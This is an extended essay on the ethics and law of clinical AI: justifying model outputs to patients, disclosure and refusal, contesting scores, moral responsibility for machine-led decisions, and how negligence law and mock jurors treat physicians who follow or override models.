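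*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* gives the example of Alice, who would endure chemotherapy if it let her live to see her granddaughter's birth. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy suits her. A black-box system might still recommend palliative care, even if its designers had trained it to maximise years of life, perhaps because it has estimated that chemotherapy would not give her enough time. If Bob always ignores the system, it is useless, but if he simply follows it, he may override Alice's values. He can't tell from the system's general goal whether to follow its recommendation.

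Bob's problem is much smaller if the system gives predictions instead of a recommendation. Suppose it estimates Alice's chance of surviving until the birth with and without chemotherapy, and the hospital has checked such estimates against earlier patients' outcomes. Alice can then apply her own values to the two estimates without her or Bob having to understand the network. Gerdes similarly thinks that, for opaque systems in general, approximate explanations are enough if developers also test the systems to a standard comparable to that of randomised trials.

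But testing doesn't remove every reason to want an explanation. One clinician in the bowel cancer study wanted to see what was raising each patient's risk, because a team can treat anaemia before an operation but can't do anything about age. The bleeding woman's team also needed to know this, because the main source of her risk was also the reason to operate.

### Telling patients about the model

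Many ethicists hold that clinicians who use machine learning must tell their patients. Hatherley disagrees, at least where the system only supports a clinician's decision. One argument for disclosure is that these systems carry risks, such as poor performance in a new hospital or for some ethnic groups. He answers that a hospital should fix an unsafe system or stop using it, because asking patients to accept the risk shifts responsibility away from the people who could reduce it.

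Another argument is that the information is material, meaning it would change some patients' decisions. Hatherley replies that in a homophobic society many patients might change their decisions if they learned their doctor was gay, but the doctor would have no obligation to tell them. He also uses a comparison from the legal scholar Glenn Cohen, who notes that doctors rely on vague memories of lectures, on journal articles and on how their last 30 patients did, without listing these influences for the patient.

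Comparing a score to a half-remembered lecture is persuasive when the score is one fact among many. The comparison is much weaker when the score sets the default, for example by starting a sepsis protocol, which a remembered lecture can't do. A doctor who has weighed a score can defend the judgement as her own, but if nobody has weighed it, a patient who is unaware of the score doesn't know what to question. The duty to tell patients about a score should therefore grow as more of the decision is delegated to it. Mittelstadt says that systems that deal directly with patients should identify themselves as artificial, but he considers disclosure in all other cases a harder question.

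Hatherley also warns that clinicians and companies could use disclosure to avoid blame. This is a real danger if disclosure means a line about AI in an admission form. The man with a 15% risk learns little from hearing that the clinic uses software. He would learn more from hearing that he has a choice, and that the clinic's threshold assumes a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. (What the law of negligence requires a doctor to tell him is a separate matter.)

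### Refusing a machine assessment

Patients can refuse an operation for almost any reason, but it is less clear whether they can refuse to be assessed by AI. The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that they can. Hatherley explains that, in their view, people have a right to act on rational concerns about the future of society. A patient might worry, for example, that AI will outmatch physicians, that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis, or that AI systems will come to control important institutions. She doesn't have to show that the system would harm her personally.

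Hatherley objects that the same reasoning would give patients a right to refuse managed care, in which insurers control costs by limiting the treatment they pay for. People have had rational concerns about managed care for decades, but patients have no general right to refuse it and receive care on other terms. Refusing AI will also become impractical as manufacturers build machine learning into X-ray, MRI and ECG machines. A hospital would have to maintain a second set of equipment for patients who object, with money that could have paid for other patients' care. Ploug and Holm suggest that such patients could instead ask for less use of AI, but Hatherley thinks this concession weakens the reason for a right to refuse.

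His objections are to a right to refuse any involvement of AI. A right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI alone is easier to defend, because the hospital only has to provide a clinician. In a screening programme like the MASAI trial's, a woman who didn't want AI to sort her mammogram could have two radiologists read it, as was normal before. If few women asked, this would add little work for radiologists. If many did, other women might wait longer, and a health service could fairly limit the right.

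The right would also mean little where no clinician is available. A patient who uses it may get a less accurate diagnosis, so someone should warn her. But competent adults may already refuse blood transfusions that would save their lives, so a somewhat worse diagnosis is hardly a reason to deny them this choice.

### Contesting the result

A patient may be happy for a model to assess her and still think the result is wrong. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), Ploug and Holm argue that patients should be able to contest an AI diagnosis, and that to do so they need information about the data the system used, its possible biases, how well it performs, and how work is divided between the system and health professionals.

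Patients rarely need to evaluate a neural network to have a say in a decision that uses one, so involving them doesn't have to mean burdening sick people with a task most of them can't do. A woman can point out that her record lists a disease she never had, that the model didn't take account of an earlier operation, or that she would accept more risk than the hospital assumes. She knows more about each of these than the developers do, and patients are often the clinician's best source of information that doesn't come from the model.

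Another objection concerns fairness, since educated and confident patients will probably complain more often and get more of what they ask for, possibly at the expense of others. Hospitals can reduce this problem by having clinicians ask every patient near the threshold whether their record is correct and complete, instead of waiting for complaints. In an emergency such as sepsis, there may be no time to ask before starting treatment.

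A patient who contests a risk score is entitled to have someone consider her reasons and answer them, but not to whatever treatment she prefers. The answer may be that the score was correct and the treatment would not help her. Several legal systems give people some right to human review of automated decisions, although the scope of that legal right differs from that of the moral one.

### What patients say they want

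Surveys suggest that most people want to know when AI is involved in their care and want a physician to stay in charge. In *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Platt and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 2,000 American adults. About 63% said it was "very true" that being notified was important to them, and about 5% said it was not true. Hatherley's argument implies that this preference can't establish a duty to notify patients, since people may want information that nobody owes them. The preference is still a practical reason to notify them, because they may trust a hospital less if they discover later that it didn't tell them.

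In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their healthcare provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments, while 39% said they would be comfortable. But more respondents expected AI to reduce providers' mistakes (40%) than to increase them (27%), so some of the discomfort must come from something other than fear of errors. Maris and colleagues (2024), whom Ben Hmido and colleagues cite, found that patients worried about losing the "human touch", and called for research into whether there is a right to a human doctor.

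Ploug and colleagues (2021) asked Danish adults to choose between hypothetical hospital systems that differed in several ways at once, which forced them to make trade-offs. Respondents cared most about a physician keeping final responsibility for the decision, then about whether the system's decisions could be explained, and then about whether it had been tested for discrimination.

People who see a particular tool seem less worried than people who answer questions about AI in general. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* summarises a review of 26 studies of what patients and clinicians think of AI decision aids. Patients often found the aids understandable and useful, whereas clinicians worried about outdated information, missing risk factors, bias, and too much or too little treatment. These tools help patients choose, so patients' approval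 of them may not extend to a score that triggers action without their input.

Attitudes may also change quickly. Gerdes thinks patients could come to prefer an accurate machine to a physician they trust, and the American and Danish surveys all predate the recent spread of AI in clinical work. Patients also disagree with one another. If a hospital required a physician to make every diagnosis because 60% of patients would be uncomfortable otherwise, it would ignore the 39% who would be comfortable with AI, some of whom might get an answer sooner without a physician.

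## Who is morally responsible for a machine-led decision

The Danish adults surveyed by Ploug and colleagues cared most about a physician keeping final responsibility for decisions. This could involve more than one demand, because a physician can be responsible for what happens to a patient in several ways. For example, a physician may be able to explain a decision without being to blame for its result.

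### Four kinds of accountability

*AI and Responsibility* (Kiener, 2024) borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver caused the accident, and although he isn't to blame, he still owes the parents an account of what happened. It would be callous of him to call it bad luck and walk away. Someone, perhaps his employer, may also owe the family help or money.

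When people call a clinician accountable for harm to a patient, they may mean any of four things:

1. She caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. She is blameworthy, so others may fairly resent or criticise her for it.
3. She owes an explanation of what she did and why, above all to the patient or the family.
4. She owes repair, such as an apology, further treatment, money or a change that prevents a repeat.

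One kind of responsibility can apply without the others. A physician who skips an important check out of laziness is blameworthy even if the patient is unharmed. A hospital may owe help to a patient whose injury none of its staff could have prevented, whether or not the law makes it pay.

Opaque software makes a decision harder to explain, but not impossible. A physician may not know why a neural network gave her patient a low score, but she can say why she relied on the score and what else she considered. Kiener distinguishes the duty to answer for one's conduct from the ability to give a technical explanation. If nobody was at fault, he thinks a short, honest answer can be enough.

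*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, divides accountability differently, into legal liability and the duties of clinicians, hospitals and vendors. It finds all four poorly specified. In one study it covers, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it was unclear who was responsible for 12 missed cases.

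### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems to meet the conditions for being held responsible. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines create such gaps. With ordinary products, the manufacturer and the user divide responsibility according to the operating manual, which may be unwritten. If someone burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, because knowing how candles normally behave gives him control. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

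Matthias thinks this arrangement fails when a machine changes its own rules. He imagines an elevator that learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making her miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its program since leaving the factory.

His reasoning can apply to a case in which a physician sends a patient home because an opaque model gave the patient a low risk score, and the patient then dies.

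1. People are responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what they did.
2. The physician could not know that the score was wrong, or had too little control over a decision that largely depended on it.
3. The developer could not foresee the model's error about this patient.
4. Nobody else had the necessary knowledge and control.
5. So nobody is responsible for the death.

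Matthias's elevator keeps learning while people use it. If a developer trains a risk model once and then leaves it unchanged, people have more control, because they can test it on old records and know it will treat the same data the same way tomorrow. They still can't see what a neural network has learned or failed to learn, which also worried Matthias.

One of Matthias's examples is software that researchers built to find lung cancer cells in biopsy images, for use where no senior pathologist is available. They made missed cancers very unlikely but took less care to avoid false alarms, which can cost patients money and cause distress. Matthias thinks the programmer isn't responsible for the false alarms, since the programmer made the safer trade-off and the software's limits were clear beforehand. In a footnote, he considers having an expert verify every diagnosis, but says this would defeat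 the purpose of a machine meant for places without experts.

Hospitals have experts, but even experts can miss an AI's errors. In the British eye-tracking experiment, experienced readers often missed the cancers that the AI had missed. A physician's approval doesn't give her control over an error she is unlikely to notice.

### Is anyone responsible after all?

A physician using an opaque model can't see why a score is low, but she can still know how often low scores are wrong. In the hypothetical hospital, about 1 in 87 patients without an alert developed sepsis. If she knows this and sends home a man who looks ill, she is taking a risk with him. Not knowing that his score is wrong is a poor excuse if she has time to examine him.

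If he looks well and nothing else suggests a problem, she is more like a physician whose patient has a falsely reassuring blood test. Most people would say that nobody is to blame, and they would not conclude that blood tests threaten morality. Matthias accepts that such cases also occur without learning machines. He says that if a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. He fears that learning machines will make these cases much more common.

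The developer could foresee errors about people like this man, though not the specific error about him. A team that sets a threshold at 80% sensitivity knows that it will miss about one case in five. If this is the best available trade-off, the team has done nothing wrong, but it still owes an explanation. If it hid a known weakness or never looked for one, it is also to blame. Even Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a machine without properly advertising its dangers.

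The weakest premise is that nobody else had enough knowledge and control. Someone at the hospital chose the model, decided which patients to use it on and wrote the rule that linked a low score to discharge. A hospital can also meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition if, before the model goes live, it names someone who understands the model to be responsible for it. That person can't predict each death either, but can decide what error rate is acceptable and stop using the model if the actual rate is higher.

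Some philosophers doubt that a group can be responsible. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a paper which argues that the people who develop an AI system have only their involvement with the same machine in common, and that this doesn't make them a moral unit. This is plausible for programmers at several companies who have never met. A hospital is different because it has a board, written policies and a duty of care to the patient, and it can apologise, pay compensation and change its rules. But individuals can use the hospital's responsibility to avoid their own, so a hospital that accepts responsibility should still say which of its people made the decision.

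Kiener challenges the premise that responsibility requires knowledge and control. He argues that a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did everything right. He imagines a self-driving car that speeds up because its software, designed by Carol, mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Its owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres with less grip, and the car skids. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. In Kiener's view, Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole accident, because a person's responsibility does not shrink as more people become involved. Someone who contributed less may have a weaker duty to answer, but she still has one.

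On one view, AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, and the difficulty is dealing with so many responsible people. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility. He disagrees both with pessimists who want to restrict or ban autonomous systems and with optimists who think there is a gap but people can bridge it.

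Kiener's argument counts against part of Matthias's claim. Matthias says that calling someone responsible can mean either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or that others may rightly resent or praise her. Kiener gives good reason to think that people can owe an explanation for harm they could not have prevented. But this does not refute Matthias's point about blame, since the lorry driver in Kiener's example isn't blameworthy. A machine, like a blood test, can cause harm that is nobody's fault, and the patient may still be owed an explanation and repair.

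### The moral crumple zone

A more common danger may be that people blame someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame in a similar way, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot had switched off, so the pilots suddenly had to take over in a confusing situation.

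The same thing could happen on a hospital ward. In this invented case, a 70-year-old man is recovering from a hip operation. A model recalculates his risk of deterioration every hour, and the hospital has nurses check patients with low scores every eight hours instead of the usual four. He takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, so his pulse stays normal as an infection spreads, and his score stays low.

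At midnight he tells the nurse, who has 12 other patients, that he feels strange. She phones the physician on call, who is covering four wards. The physician sees the low score and decides to visit in the morning. Under the old schedule, a nurse would have checked the man again at four. By eight he is in septic shock, and he dies two days later.

The vendor had found in its own tests that the model missed more patients on beta-blockers, and had mentioned this deep in a technical document. The hospital committee that approved the model never read the document or tested the model on the hospital's patients. But investigators who start at the bedside may conclude only that staff failed to recognise a deteriorating patient, and the hospital may send the nurse for retraining.

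| | Contributed to the death? | To blame? | What they should explain | What repair they owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Very little, since she passed on the warning | No | What she saw and did | Perhaps only an expression of sorrow |
| Physician | Probably, by not examining him | Partly, unless sicker patients needed him | Why he waited | An apology, if he could have come |
| Hospital | Probably, by halving the checks | Yes, for relying on a model it had not tested | How the whole arrangement failed | Help for the family and a safer protocol |
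| Vendor | Probably, through the model's known weakness | Yes, for burying the warning | What its tests had found | A better model and a clear warning to other hospitals |

Several people are responsible for the decision, and each can truthfully tell the family that the others are too. The hospital should be the first to answer to them, because it set up the arrangement and can find out what the others did. It shouldn't leave the family to collect four partial explanations.

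People can also use the idea of a crumple zone to excuse too much. Suppose the man was confused and cold, and the nurse noticed but didn't phone because his score was low. She would deserve some of the blame, because she had information independent of the score and the authority to act on it. The committee would still have been just as careless. The nurse is a scapegoat only if people blame her for something she could not reasonably have prevented.

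Suppose instead that the vendor gave a clear warning, the hospital tested the model and kept the four-hour checks, and the man deteriorated too quickly for anyone to save him. Nobody would be to blame, but the hospital would still owe his family an explanation, and perhaps help.

### What clinicians think they are responsible for

Many clinicians seem willing to accept responsibility for decisions that involve AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies and found that 27 discussed accountability. Thirteen papers held that the clinician remains responsible, and only two noted that vendors, developers and workflow designers increasingly influence decisions. The review describes this as a mismatch between responsibility and control, which is close to Elish's concern. Researchers discuss accountability more often than they test it, so these counts show what researchers believe,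 not which arrangement is safest for patients.

Ulizio, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, held focus groups with 19 clinicians, developers, patient advocates and others connected with the Texas Medical Center in Houston. The participants disagreed about who should be accountable. Some wanted providers, hospitals and developers to share the responsibility. One provider said that if a model breaks six months after a hospital introduces it and nobody is monitoring it, the hospital is accountable too. Others replied that sharing responsibility might leave patients wondering who is responsible for their care, and that providers will catch fewer mistakes if they aren't accountable for them.

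The point about catching mistakes is a reason to hold clinicians to account in future, but it can't show that a particular clinician deserves blame for a past error. It also assumes that clinicians miss errors because they lack motivation. The primary care physician with the Monday list needs more time, which the threat of blame won't give her. One clinician in Houston thought it more useful to build systems that prevent errors than to look for someone to blame.

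AI may also change how responsible clinicians feel. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany about their use of language models. Eleven said responsibility stays with the physician. Seven were concerned that AI support could make physicians feel less responsible or hand decisions over to it. Trainees described AI as an outside perspective that could make a decision feel easier, although their responsibility had not changed. One thought a manufacturer could share responsibility only if it accepted legal responsibility for its product's answers.

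This relief isn't always a bad sign, because talking to a colleague can have the same effect. But software, unlike a colleague, can't answer for its advice afterwards. A trainee who checks less because she feels relieved is still responsible for the decision, even though she has partly stopped making it. The interviews can't show how often this happens, and Dreher and colleagues acknowledge that some trainees may have given the answers they thought were expected.

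In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a psychiatrist expected to be liable if he followed a bad AI recommendation, but didn't know whether the hospital or the software company would be liable as well. He said the uncertainty made AI-assisted decisions feel "like standing on sand." In *Bridging perspectives*, most AI experts and clinicians thought clinicians should have final responsibility, but some of the experts added that responsibility may shift back to developers who don't explain clearly what a system is for.

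### Can a machine own the outcome?

Parsons and Rodman defend the clinicians' view in the Annals of Internal Medicine. UVA Research News reports that they accept that AI can match or exceed physicians at some diagnostic tasks. But choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and many patients differ from the people in clinical trials, or have different goals. Good medicine therefore often departs from the technically correct answer, and they argue that someone must take responsibility when it does.

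They describe the physician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows." In their view, AI can't take over this role because it has nothing to lose. A clinician who expects to see the patient again will also consider which choices would preserve their relationship if things went badly.

One objection is that having something to lose doesn't always improve a decision. The endocrinologist in the BMJ example had reason to order a needless biopsy because she might be blamed for leaving the nodule alone. An assessor with no fear of blame might serve that patient better. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. If two patients need the last intensive care bed, for example, leaving the choice to a machine might spare a physician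 the burden of choosing. But the family of the patient who didn't get the bed would still deserve an explanation, and the hospital that used the machine would have to give it.

The strongest reply to Parsons and Rodman is that a clinician need not decide each case, even though software can't be responsible for an outcome. In many hospital laboratories, software releases routine blood results without anyone approving each one, and the laboratory's director is still responsible for them. A physician could be responsible for an insulin-dosing system in the same way, by setting its limits, monitoring its results and dealing with the patients it harms. If the system made half as many serious errors as physicians do, most patients would probably accept this arrangement.

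Parsons and Rodman's argument also counts against having clinicians approve decisions in name only. They say ownership is real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in its outcome. The physician with 200 patients on her list doesn't reason about most of them, so her signature makes her easy to blame without giving her real ownership. Her clinic should either give her time to think about each patient or name someone to be responsible for the whole system.

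Their argument is much stronger for choices that depend on a patient's goals. The head of a hospital's AI programme can answer for its error rate, but she has never met Alice, who wants to live to see her granddaughter born. If Alice has chemotherapy and it goes badly, her family will want to talk to someone who knew what she hoped for and helped her choose.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) similarly separate the duties that a professional can't delegate from the responsibilities that hospitals, developers and others share, and from the authority that stays with the patient. They don't want surgeons to bear sole responsibility for failures of software design or regulation. But they also argue that a surgeon who repeatedly ignores a well-tested system without good reason may be as irresponsible as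 one who follows it uncritically. A clinician who insists on making the final decision must therefore also answer for the harm her overrides cause.

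## Negligence law when following the model is normal practice

A clinician can owe a family an explanation for overriding a model without having broken the law. To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to prove that the clinician owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and caused the injury by doing so. The standard of care is what the law expects of a reasonably competent professional. It depends partly on what other professionals do, so it can change once most of them follow a model.

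### How courts set the standard of care

John Bolam suffered severe injuries when a hospital gave him electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant and without holding him down. Doctors in the 1950s disagreed about both precautions. The hospital won *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) under the rule that doctors aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. English courts still use this rule.

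By itself, this rule could protect bad practice that is common in a profession. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) concerned a child who died after doctors did not intubate him. The hospital won again, but the House of Lords said that the medical opinion supporting a doctor must have a logical basis. The legal scholar Berz (2026) notes in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that courts have since used *Bolitho* to question doctors who did not use an available diagnostic technology. A court could also question doctors who ignore a good model, even if most of their colleagues ignore it too.

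*Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) changed what doctors must tell patients. An obstetrician had not warned a diabetic woman that her baby's shoulders might get stuck during birth, and the baby was born with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would.

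Berz thinks that if a model is known to be less accurate for a group of patients, the lower accuracy may be a material risk for someone in that group. If nobody has tested the model on the group, she thinks the doctor may have nothing to disclose, because the duty to disclose requires a clinically significant risk, not just abstract uncertainty. This gives hospitals an odd incentive not to test, since those that look for weaknesses would have more to tell patients. Courts could correct this by treating the failure to test as negligent.

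American negligence law varies by state, and lay juries usually decide cases after hearing experts from both sides. Traditionally, physicians could defend themselves by showing they had followed the custom of their profession. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, report that by 2009 almost half the states instead asked what a reasonable physician would do, so a physician there can be negligent even when following common practice.

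In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the best-known case against relying on custom, a court found a tug's owner negligent for not having a working radio to receive storm warnings, although few other owners had installed one. Washington's supreme court applied the same reasoning to medicine in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), holding that eye doctors should have given a patient under 40 a cheap glaucoma test even though the profession did not routinely test people that young. No other court followed *Helling* directly.

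### Following the model or departing from it

A physician can follow a model or depart from it, and the model can be right or wrong.

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She follows it** | The patient gets the right treatment and has no reason to sue | The patient suffers harm, and a court asks whether it was reasonable to rely on the model |
| **She departs from it** | The patient suffers harm, and a court asks whether it was reasonable to depart | The patient avoids harm, and no court hears about it |

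Lawsuits come almost entirely from two of these cases, and the physician's position in both depends on how widely the model is used. While the model is new, she risks liability if she follows it and gives an unusual treatment that turns out badly. If she ignores it and treats the patient as most of her colleagues would, she has a good defence even if the model was right.

These positions reverse once most physicians follow the model. Froomkin and colleagues expect physicians who use it to face less risk of liability, even though the law then demands more accuracy, because the standard of care requires using it. A physician who departs from the model has to explain why. Following it would still be negligent if any reasonable physician could see that its diagnosis was absurd.

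When following the model is normal practice, negligence law can reward a physician for deferring to it even when she has good reason not to. Suppose she must choose between her usual dose and the one a model recommends, and the wrong choice would be equally harmful in either case. From what she knows about the patient, she thinks the model is 70% likely to be wrong. Using her usual dose would cut the risk of harm from 70% to 30%.

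But suppose courts would hold her liable in 10% of cases where following the model caused harm and in 40% of cases where departing from it did. Following the model then gives her a 7% chance of liability (0.7 × 0.1), while departing gives her a 12% chance (0.3 × 0.4). Departing lowers her risk of liability only if she is more than 80% sure that the model is wrong, even though it is better for the patient once she is more than 50% sure.

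The liability rates are invented, and a physician can lower the second, 40%, by recording a good reason for departing from the model. Adam Hart, the nurse in Nevada, could point to a dialysis catheter. If such evidence reduced the rate to 10%, departing would be safer for the physician as well as the patient. A physician is therefore under the most pressure to defer when her reason is hard to prove afterwards, such as an impression, based on experience, that a patient looks ill.

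### Will the law require a better machine?

Froomkin and colleagues argue that once a model is demonstrably better than physicians at a kind of diagnosis, American malpractice law will require its use. They expect this to happen quickly, because a hospital can send its data to software elsewhere instead of buying a machine. X-rays also became the standard of care quickly. In 1910, a Washington court thought a jury would have to decide whether failing to take one was negligent. By 1928, an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to support a claim.

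They regard this as a danger as well as a benefit. A physician who overrides the better machine takes a "terrible malpractice risk", so physicians will stop overriding it. Hospitals will then employ fewer physicians, and medicine may lose the people who could notice the machine's errors or discover better treatments.

Courts can also require a technology too early. Early studies suggested that electronic fetal monitoring would halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined these predictions, but patients continued to win lawsuits against doctors who had not used the monitoring properly or at all. If courts treated a risk model the same way, physicians might have to keep following it after the evidence no longer supported it.

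One remedy would be to hold physicians liable for overriding a model only if they were grossly negligent, while keeping the ordinary rules for those who should have overridden it but didn't. Froomkin and colleagues worry that physicians would then override too often. They prefer to define the standard of care as a model plus meaningful review by a physician, and to judge each override by the ordinary rules.

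They admit that this would be expensive and that some patients might not afford the care. It could also make care less accurate if reviewers introduce more errors than they correct. Current patients would in effect accept some worse diagnoses so that medicine keeps people who can check the machines. The proposal also doesn't fully remove the pressure to defer to the model, because a jury would still judge an override after learning that the model had been right.

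Berz, writing about English law, argues that physicians don't have to defer to a model just because it is statistically superior. A model that is better on average may be worse for some patients, and physicians often can't tell whether its training data resemble the people they treat. It may also outperform the average doctor but not the doctor in the case.

Berz's last argument is weaker than the others. English law holds doctors to an objective standard, so a doctor can't excuse a mistake on the grounds that she is less skilled than her colleagues. A less skilled doctor has more reason to defer to the model. Berz also says that the law is concerned with the particular patient and not the average, but a patient harmed because a doctor ignored a better model is a particular patient too.

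The two articles disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Froomkin and colleagues assume that researchers have already shown that the machine is better and have looked for patterns in its errors, whereas Berz doubts that the usual performance figures show it is better. She also accepts that physicians may have to justify departing from a model once professional bodies endorse it or most physicians rely on it. Unease alone would not justify refusing to use an endorsed model, but evidence of bias or a patient's informed refusal could. English physicians could then face much of the pressure that Froomkin and colleagues predict.

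### Transparency and missing records

Berz proposes a two-stage transparency test. Before a hospital adopts a model, clinicians need to know what it is for, what data it was trained on and where it performs badly. She calls this pre-deployment transparency. Clinicians should normally use the model, or explain why they did not, if they have this information, regulators have approved the model and a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends it.

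Clinicians also need post-deployment interpretability, meaning that they can understand in medical terms why the model produced a particular result. For example, the screen might show which facts about the patient most influenced the result, how uncertain the estimate is, and whether the patient is unlike those in the training data. Berz thinks a clinician has no duty to follow a result that comes without such information.

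In one invented case, a beta-blocker kept a man's pulse normal while he developed sepsis after a hip operation, and the model gave him a low risk score. The hospital had overlooked the vendor's warning about such patients, so the model failed the pre-deployment stage and the physician had no duty to rely on the score. Relying on it would also have been a poor defence, because the nurse had reported that the man felt strange. Berz argues that when the consequences could be grave, a doctor may have to investigate further because there is no visible reason for a result.

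Suppose that NICE had recommended the model, every clinician had read a clear warning about beta-blockers, and the screen showed that a normal pulse was the main reason for the low score. The model would pass both stages, but the physician would be in a worse position than before because she would have had the information she needed to see that the score was falsely reassuring. A transparent model can therefore strengthen the duty to depart from it as well as the duty to follow it. If the patient wasn't taking a beta-blocker and had no other signs of illness, NICE's recommendation would give the physician a good defence.

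A hospital could satisfy the interpretability stage with a heatmap that doesn't help anyone find errors. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, point out that an explanation of an opaque model only approximates how it works and can mislead, and that physicians don't always use explanations well. A model without explanations might still be very reliable, and patients would suffer if doctors felt free to ignore it. The model's results on the hospital's own patients should probably count for more than an explanation.

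Patients also need evidence of what the model did. Berz argues that courts may draw an adverse inference, which means counting missing evidence against the party that should have kept it. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements, so the Court of Appeal took a more favourable view of the claimant's evidence. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court refused to draw such an inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it.

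Suppose the hospital in the hip case had overwritten the man's hourly scores. The physician remembers a low score at midnight, but the family suspects the score had already risen by then. If the hospital had a duty to keep the scores, a court could accept the family's account more readily. That might establish what the physician saw, but the family would still have to prove that treatment at midnight would probably have saved the man. If the hospital had no such duty, *Shawe-Lincoln* suggests the missing scores might not help the family at all.

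The EU's AI Act will strengthen such claims in member states, because it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. But German patients, for example, normally have at least three years to sue, so unless another rule required a hospital to keep the logs, it could lawfully delete them long before a family consulted a lawyer.

### How mock jurors judge physicians

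Courts have decided too few negligence cases about medical AI for researchers to study the rulings, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases instead. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 to judge a physician treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the choice harmed the patient. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

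Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with American and German adults in 2023. The average ratings were:

| Physician's decision | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | Germany, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Accepts advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
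| Rejects advice to give the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Rejects advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

Physicians did best when they followed both the AI and standard care. Those who rejected unusual advice got little or no credit for keeping to standard care, which counts against the older worry that malpractice law would stop physicians from following AI. But if following the model becomes customary, its advice will usually match standard care, and physicians will mostly be choosing between following both and departing from both. The American samples showed the largest gap between those two decisions, which are in the top and bottom rows.

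That gap fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. The penalty for rejecting the AI may be weakening, but the studies recruited people through different companies. Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians were more lenient than the public, but they too rated accepting standard advice (6.03) above rejecting it (5.31).

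In later experiments, participants gave judgments closer to a verdict. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people considered radiologists who had missed an abnormality. When the abnormality was a brain bleed and the case did not mention AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. This fell to 50% if an AI system had also missed the bleed, but rose to nearly 75% if the AI had found it.

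Some of this increase is reasonable, since the AI's success is evidence that the bleed was visible. But jurors see a biased sample of AI warnings. Nobody sues when a radiologist correctly dismisses a false alarm, so jurors hear only about dismissed warnings that turned out to be true. Most sepsis alerts in the hypothetical hospital were false, but every dismissed alert in a lawsuit over untreated sepsis would be a true one.

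Information about error rates can partly correct this impression. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. According to Brown University, learning the error rates generally made participants more sympathetic to radiologists. Hospitals therefore have a legal reason, as well as a medical one, to measure how often a model is wrong.

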